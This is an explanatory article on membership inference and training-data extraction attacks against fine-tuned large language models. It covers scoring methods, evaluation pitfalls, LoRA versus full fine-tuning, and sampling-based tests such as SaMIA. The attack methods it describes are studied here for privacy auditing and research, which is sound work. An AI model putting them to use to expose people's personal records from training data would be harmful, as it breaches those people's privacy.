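# Membership inference and memorisation of fine-tuning data in large language models: what output-similarity gaps reveal

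## What do membership inference and memorisation mean?

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data, based on the model's behaviour. For a large language model, the record is usually a text, such as a news article, a medical note or a question with its answer. The task is possible because training can leave information about a specific text in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This is called memorisation, and it leads the model to give that text an unusually high probability. Membership inference matters to publishers who suspect that a company used their articles, and to people whose personal details may be in a training set. Most of them can see only the model's output.

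### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats. A program can also score an existing text by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it.

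p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token n | all earlier tokens)

Long products of small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take the logarithm of the text's probability, change its sign and usually average over the tokens. They call the result the loss. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The text then has a probability of 0.009 and an average loss of about 1.18. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the average loss would be about 0.11. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the training texts.

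Developers usually train large language models in stages. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on a large and varied corpus, which produces a model that continues text well but follows instructions poorly. The model is then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset, often pairs of instructions and responses. A customer can add a further round of fine-tuning. OpenAI, for instance, has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which already follows instructions. "Base model" here means the model as it stood before the fine-tuning under study, so GPT-3.5-Turbo is the base model for that customer's data, whatever training it had earlier.

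Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, which takes much less computing power.

A text is a member if the training data contained it, and a non-member otherwise. When a model is trained in several stages, membership has to be defined for a particular stage's data, since a Wikipedia passage can be a member of the pretraining data and a non-member of the fine-tuning data. The definition also has to account for near-copies, because a model that trained on a passage with one comma moved has, for most purposes, trained on the passage. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) does this by fixing a length, a measure of difference and a tolerance, and counting a passage as a member if the training data contained anything within the tolerance. This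 makes non-membership a stricter condition, because keeping the exact file out of training is no longer enough.

### From shadow models to a score and a threshold

Statisticians had already studied how to use summary statistics about a dataset to tell whether it includes a particular person's data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) extended this question to machine learning. They attacked classifiers, including models trained on shopping records by Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They first trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data they controlled, so they knew which records each shadow model had been trained on. They then used the shadow models' outputs to train a second model to distinguish members (records in the training data) from non-members. On the shopping records, the method reached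 a median accuracy of 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes a test that needs much less computation and works almost as well. Training lowers a model's loss on members, so the test treats a low loss as a sign of membership. The paper also links the leak to overfitting, meaning that a model does much better on its training data than on fresh data from the same source. It shows that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. The proof constructs a training procedure whose models perform normally on fresh data but still reveal membership to anyone who knows which special queries to send.

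Nearly every later test has the same form. It computes a score for the candidate text (the text whose membership is in question) and declares the text a member if the score exceeds a threshold. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, write this as

A(x) = 1 if S(x) > κ, and 0 otherwise,

where S is the score and κ the threshold. In the simplest case S is the average log-probability of the text, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The weakness of that choice is easy to see. A standard licence notice or a cliché has a low loss under any competent model, whether or not the model trained on that copy of it. Better scores therefore compare the model with a reference model, which supplies an estimate of how predictable the text is anyway.

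### Memorised text that does not come out

Extraction goes further than membership inference because it gets the model to reproduce memorised training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) established it for large language models in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which studied OpenAI's GPT-2. The model was only slightly overfitted, with a training loss about 10% below its loss on fresh text. The team generated 600,000 samples, ranked them with scores much like those of a membership test, and inspected 1,800. Of these, 604 contained text that GPT-2 had memorised from its training data, including names, phone numbers and computer code. The average loss had hidden this memorisation because only a minority of training texts had abnormally low losses.

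Successful extraction implies membership, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) puts it, but membership does not imply that extraction will succeed. Memorisation does not imply it either, mostly because a memorised passage can still have a very low probability. Suppose a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5. The whole passage then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. If a comparable passage that the model never trained on gets 0.1 per token, its probability is 10⁻⁵⁰. A difference of some 35 orders of magnitude would be strong evidence of memorisation, but sampling would practically never produce the passage. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻²¹, Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 95% chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts,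 or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second.

The same gap between memorisation and extraction appears with real books. Cooper and colleagues scored every overlapping 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code* under Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They set the threshold for memorisation using a newer novel by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. By that threshold, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries.

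How much memorised text a model reproduces also depends on the prompt. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of π, always taking the most probable next token. When Carlini and colleagues changed the prompt to "pi is 3.14159", the same procedure gave 799 digits. So a failed extraction may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

A text can rank high on a membership test and still be hard to extract. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a model of 140 million parameters that had gone through its pretraining data once. The membership test was one of the strongest known, calibrated with 128 reference models. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members. None of the 713 was extractable with meaningful probability, and the one that came closest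 would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing. The model is small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to models that went through a small fine-tuning set several times. But it suggests that membership tests and extraction pick up different signals, and that neither can replace the other.

### What the tester can see

How good a score can be depends on what the tester has access to. There are roughly three levels.

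- **Text only.** The tester sends prompts and reads the responses. This is the usual position of someone outside the company: Zhou and colleagues note that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude returned only text. A score then has to come from the wording. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), for example, measures how much of the candidate text's surface wording turns up in sampled outputs.
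- **Token probabilities.** The tester also learns the probability that the model gave to each token of a text of the tester's choosing, and can compute the loss directly. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) points out that this is more than many commercial interfaces provide.
- **Weights.** The tester has the model itself and can read its internal activations or compute gradients, which show how training on a text would change each weight. Anyone can do this with a model whose developer has published the weights. For commercial services it is rarely realistic.

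The names for these levels often cause confusion. Carlini and colleagues called their access to GPT-2 "black-box" although it included the probability of any sequence. Niu and colleagues call that "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for access to text alone. The success rate of a "black-box" test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of access the testers had. The boundary between the levels is also not strict, since anyone who can sample the next word repeatedly can estimate its probability from the frequencies, though this takes many queries.

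### How often a test is right

Lowering the threshold makes a test flag more members but also wrongly flag more non-members. The share of members flagged is the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of non-members flagged is the false positive rate (FPR). Researchers summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

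A test's AUC does not show how reliable the test is when it is most confident that someone is a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. Its AUC is only about 0.51, yet it completely breaches the privacy of the members it identifies. They also ran the plain loss test on an image classifier, using an even mix of members and non-members. The test was right 60% of the time overall because it was good at recognising non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low fixed FPR, such as 0.1%.

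Even with that number, we cannot tell how far to trust a flag unless we know what share of the tested texts are members. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports a TPR of 46.7% at an FPR of 1%, and an AUC of 0.961, for a test that uses token probabilities. The target was a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on news texts with LoRA. Suppose someone runs this test on 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 are members. It flags 467 of the members and 1% of the 99,000 non-members, which is 990 texts. Only 32% of the 1,457 flags are right.

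The general formula, which Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use to judge attacks on classifiers, is

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR),

where precision is the share of flags that are right and b is the base rate, the share of members among the texts tested. With the same TPR and FPR, the precision depends heavily on b:

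| Members among 100,000 texts | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 467 | 990 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 4,670 | 900 | 84% |
| 50,000 | 23,350 | 500 | 98% |

Most published evaluations resemble the bottom row. Ilić and colleagues used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, which is sensible for comparing tests but reveals little about how well they would work in a search through a large pool. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues made this criticism early, in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), and found that the attacks of the time failed once members were rare. Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95% when one text in ten is a member, and the news-text figures fall short of that. If the pool held only 1,000 members and the test still caught 467 of them, it would reach 95% precision only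 if it falsely flagged no more than about 24 of the 99,000 non-members. In practice, a threshold that strict would catch fewer members.

A publisher that has independent reasons to suspect a model was trained on its text starts from a higher base rate than someone testing texts at random. The publisher has to defend that base rate, because membership scores don't provide it.

### Two kinds of output-similarity gap

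Someone who suspects that a model was fine-tuned on particular texts will usually start by checking whether its outputs resemble them. The degree of resemblance is hard to interpret without a comparison. An output-similarity gap is a difference in how closely outputs match reference texts, and there are two ways to obtain one.

The tester can use a single model and compare its answers with texts that were in its fine-tuning data and texts that were not. If the answers are closer to the fine-tuning texts, training is one explanation. The other is a distribution shift, meaning that the two groups of texts already differed before training. The fine-tuning texts might be older, more formulaic or on better-known topics, in which case any model would match them more closely.

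Alternatively, the tester can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model on the same texts, so that differences between groups of texts don't affect the comparison. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the base model as the ideal reference because it best isolates what the model memorised during fine-tuning.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows why a fine-tuned model's outputs should be compared with the base model's. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on Dolly, a set of 15,011 instructions and responses that Databricks published in April 2023, well after the model's own training data ended in September 2021. Then they counted how often the answer to an instruction was very close in meaning to the response in the dataset (a score above 0.95 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity). In four categories with a total of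 9,157 records, the fine-tuned model produced 1,490 close matches. The base model had never trained on Dolly but still produced 620, so a close match alone does not prove memorisation. One of the base model's matches was for a riddle about the name of Alice's parents' third daughter, which has only one sensible answer.

The gap also varied widely between task types. Close matches rose from 168 to 869 out of 2,136 on classification tasks, but only from 263 to 290 out of 1,506 on information-retrieval tasks. A tester who looked only at information retrieval would have found many matches and almost no gap, although the fine-tuning had used every record.

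This comparison does not show whether fine-tuning on *these* texts caused the change, because fine-tuning also teaches a model a format, a tone and a subject. If Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on a different set of short, plain answers to similar instructions, the outputs might well have moved towards Dolly's responses too, and the before-and-after counts do not show by how much.

A tester can combine the comparisons by measuring how much the fine-tuned model differs from its base model, both on the suspect texts and on similar texts that were not in the fine-tuning data. Ilić and colleagues score each text this way and set the threshold using non-members. They knew which texts were non-members because they had fine-tuned the models themselves. An outsider has to find such texts and show that they were never used for fine-tuning and that they resemble the suspect texts in everything else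 that affects the score.

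## Why does fine-tuning leave a stronger trace than pretraining?

Fine-tuning changes the probability of almost every text, including texts outside the fine-tuning data. A membership test can only work if training on a text changes that text's probability more than training on similar texts does. We can see from a single training step where this extra change comes from and why it is usually larger after fine-tuning than after pretraining.

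### What one training step does to a text

In each step, the training program takes a small batch of records and computes a gradient for each. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss on that record would rise if the weight increased. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights a short distance, set by the learning rate η, in the opposite direction.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, worked out what such a step does to the loss on any text, whether or not the text is in the batch. For the log-probability of a text x, their result is

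change in log p(x) ≈ η × g(x) · G,

where g(x) is the gradient of the loss on x and G is the average gradient of the batch. The dot is an inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the products. (Loss here means the total over the text's tokens, so a fall in the loss is an equal rise in log p(x).) The result is positive if the changes that help with the batch also help with x, and negative if they hurt.

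If x is itself one of the b records in the batch, then G includes g(x), and the change has two parts:

change in log p(x) ≈ (η/b) × |g(x)|² + (η/b) × (sum of g(x) · g(z) over the other records z).

The first part is the text's own contribution, which can't be negative because it is a square. This is the memorisation that a membership test is used to detect. The second part comes from the other records, which may share the text's style, format or subject. A non-member gets only the second part. A near-copy of a training record has almost the same gradient as the record, so it also gets nearly all of the first part.

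The formula is an approximation for small steps. Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the inner product needs the same rescaling.

The number of records matters because of the second part, the contribution of the other records. Suppose |g(x)|² is 100 and the inner product with each other record averages 1. After one pass through 100 records, x's own contribution makes up about half of the total change. With 10,000 records it makes up about 1%, and with ten million about 0.001%. (The gradients would change during the pass, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.) The text's own contribution is equally large in all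 three cases, but the other records' contribution varies from text to text because some texts resemble the rest of the data more than others do. This variation is noise that makes the text's own contribution harder to detect, and it grows as more records act on the weights.

Repeated passes over the fine-tuning data help the tester because they change what the model learns from each text. Every record teaches the features that the records share, so the model learns most of those early. Later passes increasingly teach the details particular to each text, which the model can learn only from that text and its copies.

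Ilić and colleagues describe the change at each token as the sum of a memorisation effect and a generalisation effect, and their measurements fit this description. For tokens that the fine-tuned model still did not rank first, fine-tuning had raised the log-probability in the easiest fifth of the texts by an average of 0.31 for members and 0.04 for non-members. In the hardest fifth, the averages were 0.28 and 0.005. A rise of 0.3 makes a token about 35% more probable.

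The generalisation effect can also make a member less probable. In one experiment, Ilić and colleagues found that fine-tuning had made the members their test missed less probable on average, presumably because the other records had moved the weights in the opposite direction.

### Pretraining dilutes the trace

In their main experiments, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned each model for three passes over 10,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. One of these texts makes up one part in 10,000 of the fine-tuning set, but would make up roughly one part in 117 billion of the pretraining data if it appeared there once.

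In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that the tests of the time often barely beat guessing on pretraining data when members and non-members came from the same distribution. Those tests did not train reference models, so the poor results could have been due to the tests.

Hayes and colleagues partly settled this question by pretraining more than 4,000 reference models, which gave them a much stronger test. Across seven model sizes, from 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, the test's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 after one pass through the training data. So pretraining on a text leaves a weak but detectable trace. Commercial models are far larger and train on far more data, and these two differences probably have opposite effects on the strength of the trace.

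Hayes and colleagues also varied the number of passes while keeping the total amount of training constant. The attack's AUC against a model with 44 million parameters was 0.620 after one pass through a dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. For a model with 140 million parameters, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. These gains did not extend to the attack's most confident predictions, and at very low false positive rates it sometimes identified fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

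A small dataset alone was not enough to leave a strong trace either. For a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass on datasets of different sizes, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million examples and was below 0.7 for both the smallest set (50,000) and the largest (10 million). A model that starts from random weights probably learns too little in one pass through 50,000 examples to memorise much. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already handles language well, so a small set doesn't have this drawback.

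In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution more directly by pretraining models on ordinary web text with added book passages, biographies and test questions. They chose the number of copies of each text at random, from 0 to 256, so differences between the texts could not explain the outcome. In models with 8 billion parameters, the same number of copies generally left a weaker trace when the full training data was 500 billion tokens than when it was 100 billion.

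The order of the data also mattered. When Wei and colleagues put the added texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they put the texts only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than if the texts had been spread throughout. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that recently seen texts were easier to identify. Fine-tuning data comes after all the pretraining data, so it benefits from this recency effect, at least until someone fine-tunes the model again on something else.

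Fine-tuning also leaves a weaker trace as the dataset grows. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on increasingly large samples of Wikipedia text. The AUC of their test fell from 0.870 with 10,000 members to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. Even the lowest figure is higher than any that Hayes and colleagues got from a single pass of pretraining at the usual ratio of data to model size, although the two teams used different tests and models.

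### Passes and overfitting

One pass of fine-tuning can be enough to leave a detectable trace. Ilić and colleagues tracked GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) during full fine-tuning on XSum, a collection of news articles. At an FPR of 1%, their test identified 54.1% of members after the first pass and 90.2% after the third, while the AUC rose from 0.895 to 0.957. The gap between training and test loss also grew, which suggests a link with overfitting, but three checkpoints are too few to show how close the link is.

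In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with LoRA for ten passes over the data and ran membership inference tests after each pass. The loss on held-out texts fell at first and then rose, while the loss on the fine-tuning texts kept falling. The tests improved as the gap between the two losses widened, and after ten passes the best AUC approached 1.0, especially for Llama-2.

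Ran and colleagues argue that a developer who wants a useful model would stop much earlier, and they treat three passes as realistic. After three passes, the best AUCs for Llama-2 were 0.765 on news classification, 0.721 on chatbot conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions. Results from models trained for ten passes are therefore weak evidence of how well a test would work on a carefully trained model. Ran and colleagues make this criticism of SPV-MIA, an earlier test whose published results came from models trained for ten passes.

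Reducing overfitting weakens the trace. One common method is dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network in each training step. In experiments by Ran and colleagues, a dropout rate of 95% lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154, while the model's performance stayed fairly stable.

The standard precaution against overfitting doesn't remove the trace. Ilić and colleagues always kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out texts, and their test still identified most members after full fine-tuning. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah et al., 2022) had already described a "memorization only" phase, in which a model memorises more and more of its fine-tuning data while its performance on new text stays the same. A developer who watches only the held-out loss would miss this memorisation.

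### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The fine-tuning method can matter more than the number of passes. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on XSum, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They scored the texts with Error Zone, the token-probability test they used in their other experiments.

| Model | TPR at 1% FPR, full fine-tuning | TPR at 1% FPR, LoRA | AUC, full fine-tuning | AUC, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
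| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 0.993 | 0.553 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.835 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 0.999 | 0.840 |

Ilić and colleagues report the same training settings for both methods: up to three passes over the data, a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 16 and the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. Their list of settings omits the LoRA run on the smallest model. They tried only one LoRA configuration, with a rank of 16. The rank determines how many weights LoRA adds.

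The loss each method reached is not reported, so the comparison doesn't show that the two methods fitted the data equally well. The same settings can produce different amounts of learning, because LoRA trains far fewer weights and often needs a higher learning rate. For the smallest model, a TPR of 1.5% is barely above the 1% that guessing would give. LoRA may have prevented memorisation there, or the model may have learned very little from the data.

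Models fine-tuned with LoRA can still memorise their training data, as the near-perfect AUCs after ten passes show. Another experiment by Ran and colleagues suggests that the choice of trained weights affects memorisation even when models perform about equally well. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on short news texts, adding LoRA weights either throughout the network or only to one type of layer (the "downscale" layers). The average loss on held-out texts was almost the same, at 1.098 and 1.110, but the best AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.585 with the restricted set. In the gradient formula, the inner product covers only the weights that training can change. Training fewer weights may leave less room to store the details of one text but still be enough to learn the task.

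Results from a single LoRA configuration are weak evidence for a general conclusion. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that higher ranks increased memorisation, with diminishing returns. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* found that methods that train few weights had lower privacy risk overall, but that some design choices unexpectedly raised memorisation.

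Other experiments do check whether the LoRA model was still useful. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten passes, generated 1,000 samples from each model and ran a plagiarism detector on them. Full fine-tuning produced substantial copying, and LoRA produced almost none. Full fine-tuning also scored highest on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap used as a rough guide to usefulness, but LoRA came close. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* reports up to ten times less memorisation without a significant loss of performance, in a setting where several parties train a shared model without exchanging their data. Both results make it less likely that LoRA looks safe only because it learns less, although neither study compares models with the same loss.

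An older disagreement shows why that condition matters. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that training only a model's final layer, its "head", caused by far the most memorisation of the methods they tried, while Wang and Li found almost no copying from head-only fine-tuning. Wang and Li attribute the difference to the measure, since Mireshghallah and colleagues used membership tests rather than checking generated text for copying. But Mireshghallah and colleagues also compared the methods at the same perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), whereas Wang and Li gave each method the same number of passes through the training data. Wang and Li's "head-only" fine-tuning also included the last two transformer layers. Any of these differences could account for the opposite results.

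Current evidence suggests that LoRA leaves a weaker trace than full fine-tuning under ordinary training recipes, but nobody has measured the difference when both methods fit the training data equally well. Outsiders often don't know which method a developer used, so they can't tell how strong a trace to expect.

### Duplicates, model size and task

Each extra copy of a text adds its contribution again, so duplicates should have a strong effect. In Wang and Li's experiments, duplicates had a strong effect only with full fine-tuning. With 20 copies of each paper, the detector flagged more than half of the samples from the smallest fully fine-tuned GPT-2 as paraphrases of fine-tuning texts. With LoRA, the rate stayed near zero even at 20 copies. The total number of records was fixed, so more copies also meant fewer distinct texts.

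The number of copies needed to leave a visible trace depends on the measure. Wei and colleagues added recent Wikipedia passages to the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Four copies of a passage were enough for a statistically significant difference in loss, but a difference in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16 copies.

Larger models generally memorise more from the same data. Hayes and colleagues found that memorisation rose steadily with model size when every model trained on the same 8.3 million examples. The pattern disappeared when larger models also got proportionally more data, as is usual in pretraining. A fine-tuning set doesn't grow with the base model, so the first result is probably the better guide to fine-tuning. Wang and Li did find more copying by larger models after full fine-tuning, though not after LoRA. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in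 *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* that prompt-based fine-tuning also kept memorisation low regardless of model size.

The evidence on which fine-tuning tasks leave the strongest trace is mixed. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found much more memorisation after fine-tuning for summarisation and dialogue than for classification or translation. They ran a plagiarism detector on generated text, mostly from small, older models. In the token-probability tests by Ran and colleagues, news classification left a stronger trace than chatbot conversations. A classification record contains a whole article as well as a one-word label, and a model can assign the article a higher probability even though the task never requires generating it.

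## How is an output-similarity gap measured from text alone?

A tester who can only read a model's responses can give the model part of a candidate text and check how closely it reproduces the rest. One of the simplest tests of this kind is SaMIA, which Kaneko, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks*. It has five steps:

1. Split the candidate text in half by word count. The first half is the prefix and the second half is the suffix.
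2. Prompt the model with the prefix and sample ten continuations. The sampling is random, so the continuations differ.
3. Measure how much of the suffix's wording appears in each continuation.
4. Average the ten scores.
5. Declare the text a member if the average exceeds a threshold, chosen beforehand on other texts.

The tester prompts the model with only the prefix. A continuation may come close to the suffix just because the suffix is easy to guess, so the tester has to compare the similarity score with scores for texts not used in fine-tuning, or with the base model's score on the same text.

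Many fine-tuning records already consist of an instruction and a response, so the tester can use the instruction as the prefix and the response as the suffix.

### Measures of similarity

Suppose the suffix is "the old lighthouse keeper painted the door green every spring", and the model continues the prefix with "the old lighthouse keeper cleaned the windows every spring". Their similarity depends on the measure.

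SaMIA uses ROUGE-N, which counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the suffix that also occur in the output) / (all n-grams of the suffix).

Seven of the suffix's ten words occur in the output, so ROUGE-1 is 0.7. Four of its nine pairs of neighbouring words occur in the output, so ROUGE-2 is 0.44.

N-gram coverage ignores short matches, which often arise by chance. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* defines it as

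coverage = (suffix words inside a shared run of at least L words) / (all words of the suffix).

With L = 3, the only shared run long enough to count is "the old lighthouse keeper". It contains four of the ten words, so the coverage is 0.4. With L = 2, "every spring" also counts, and the coverage rises to 0.6.

The longest common substring is the length of the longest shared run, here four words. It is not adjusted for suffix length, so four shared words count the same in a 400-word suffix as in a ten-word one.

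The length of the output also affects the similarity score. Kaneko and colleagues allowed outputs of up to 1,024 tokens, and a long output will contain many of the suffix's common words by chance. They also tried the reverse of ROUGE-1, the share of the output's words that occur in the suffix. Using this measure instead lowered one model's average AUC from 0.66 to 0.51, perhaps because most of a long output can't match a short suffix. The N-Gram Coverage Attack, the test built on the coverage measure, avoids both problems by limiting each output to the length of the suffix.

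All these measures compare wording, so they can miss a response that paraphrases a memorised text. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of the same name that compares meaning. A separate language model, BERT, turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects what the token means in its context. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the rest of the calculation:

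R = the average, over the reference text's tokens, of the similarity to the closest token in the output

P = the average, over the output's tokens, of the similarity to the closest token in the reference text

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

BERTScore recall (R) falls if the output leaves something out, and precision (P) falls if it adds something. With R = 0.9 and P = 0.8, the BERTScore F1 is about 0.85.

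Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, where it agreed with human judgements better than existing measures did. This makes it a good measure of whether two texts mean the same thing, but shared meaning is weaker evidence of copying than shared wording. Two correct answers to a simple question can get a high BERTScore even if they were written independently.

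### Combining the samples

A tester who draws several continuations has to reduce their scores to one number, and SaMIA uses the mean. Maricato (2026) points out in *Leak It* that a model may reproduce a memorised text almost word for word in only a few samples, and averaging then hides their high scores among the lower ones.

Suppose a tester draws 50 continuations of a member. One has a coverage of 1 and the other 49 have 0.1, so the mean is about 0.12. For a non-member that is easy to guess, every continuation might have a coverage of 0.15. The non-member then has the higher mean, even though its maximum is only 0.15 and the member's is 1.

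The N-Gram Coverage Attack paper compared the mean, median, minimum and maximum on small validation sets and chose the maximum. The maximum can rise but never fall as the tester draws more samples, even for non-members, so the tester should draw the same number of samples for every text and from both the base and fine-tuned models.

### GPT-3.5-Turbo before and after Dolly

In the Dolly experiment, Zhou and colleagues used one response per instruction and a fixed cut-off, a BERTScore above 0.95. Fine-tuning ran for three passes over the dataset and otherwise used OpenAI's default settings. The table breaks down the close matches by task type and adds percentages.

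| Task type | Records | Close matches before fine-tuning | Close matches after fine-tuning | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | 1,773 | 135 (7.6%) | 151 (8.5%) | 0.9 |
| Open questions | 3,742 | 54 (1.4%) | 180 (4.8%) | 3.4 |
| Classification | 2,136 | 168 (7.9%) | 869 (40.7%) | 32.8 |
| Information retrieval | 1,506 | 263 (17.5%) | 290 (19.3%) | 1.8 |
| All four | 9,157 | 620 (6.8%) | 1,490 (16.3%) | 9.5 |

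Classification tasks make up less than a quarter of the records but account for 701 of the 870 additional matches. This is probably because the base model could already answer most of the questions correctly and only worded its answers differently. For example, a chatbot asked which of two animals is a fish might reply with a full sentence and an explanation, while the dataset's response is a single word. Fine-tuning trains the model to give short answers, and a short correct answer will often match the dataset's almost exactly, even if the model hasn't memorised the individual record.

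The answers to closed questions and information-retrieval tasks are in a given passage. There are few ways to answer correctly, so the base model's output already matched the reference responses fairly often. Fine-tuning added few matches, perhaps because a change of style couldn't fix the remaining differences.

Open-ended questions have many good answers, which explains why the base model's rate was only 1.4%. The rate more than tripled after fine-tuning. This rise is much smaller than the one for classification, but it may be better evidence of memorisation, because learning a style rarely makes two explanations of the same thing nearly identical.

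In one example, the models were asked what a verb is. The base model gave a textbook definition, a part of speech that expresses an action, occurrence or state of being. The dataset's response lists swimming, hiking, biking, roller skating and skydiving as examples, and adds that a dog can join a bike ride if a human does the pedalling. The fine-tuned model listed the same five activities in the same order, then mentioned the dog. Learning a general format would not produce that detail. Zhou and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how many of the other 1,489 matches were like it.

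### Separating memorisation from learned format

Held-out Dolly records would show how much of the rise in the table comes from memorised answers and how much from a learned answer format. Zhou and colleagues had none because they fine-tuned on the whole dataset. They used the counts for a different purpose, to motivate a dataset-level test of whether a suspect model was trained on the data. The test compares the suspect model with reference models trained with and without the data.

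Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) describe how to separate the two effects in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, where they apply a method from economics called difference-in-differences to language models:

memorisation = (change on the training records) − (change on the held-out records).

The held-out records show how much the model would have improved on such texts anyway. Subtracting that improvement leaves the effect of training on the records themselves. Lesci and colleagues mostly applied the formula to log-probabilities during pretraining, but it also works for other measures, including the share of close matches.

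Suppose someone repeats the Dolly experiment but holds back a random half of the classification records. In this invented example, the match rate rises from 8% to 41% on the training half and from 8% to 35% on the held-out half. Then 27 points of the 33-point rise come from general learning and the other 6 from memorisation. If the held-out rate stayed at 8%, the whole rise would come from memorisation.

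The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not been trained on the training records, their average similarity score would have changed by the same amount as that of the held-out records. This assumption is safe when records are randomly assigned to the two groups. Without random assignment, the groups can start with different average scores, as long as those scores would have changed by the same amount. That is risky to assume for match rates, because a group that starts at 95% has almost no room to rise.

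The gap also understates memorisation when a held-out record closely resembles a training record, because fine-tuning raises both scores and the subtraction cancels the shared increase. The experimenter should remove such pairs first.

The method also needs enough records. If the information-retrieval tasks were split in half, each half would have 753 records, and their match rates after fine-tuning would typically differ by about 2 points through chance alone. That is more than the entire rise of 1.8 points, so counting close matches could hardly detect memorisation there, even with a perfect control group. The result is also always an average for a group of records, so it doesn't identify which ones the model memorised.

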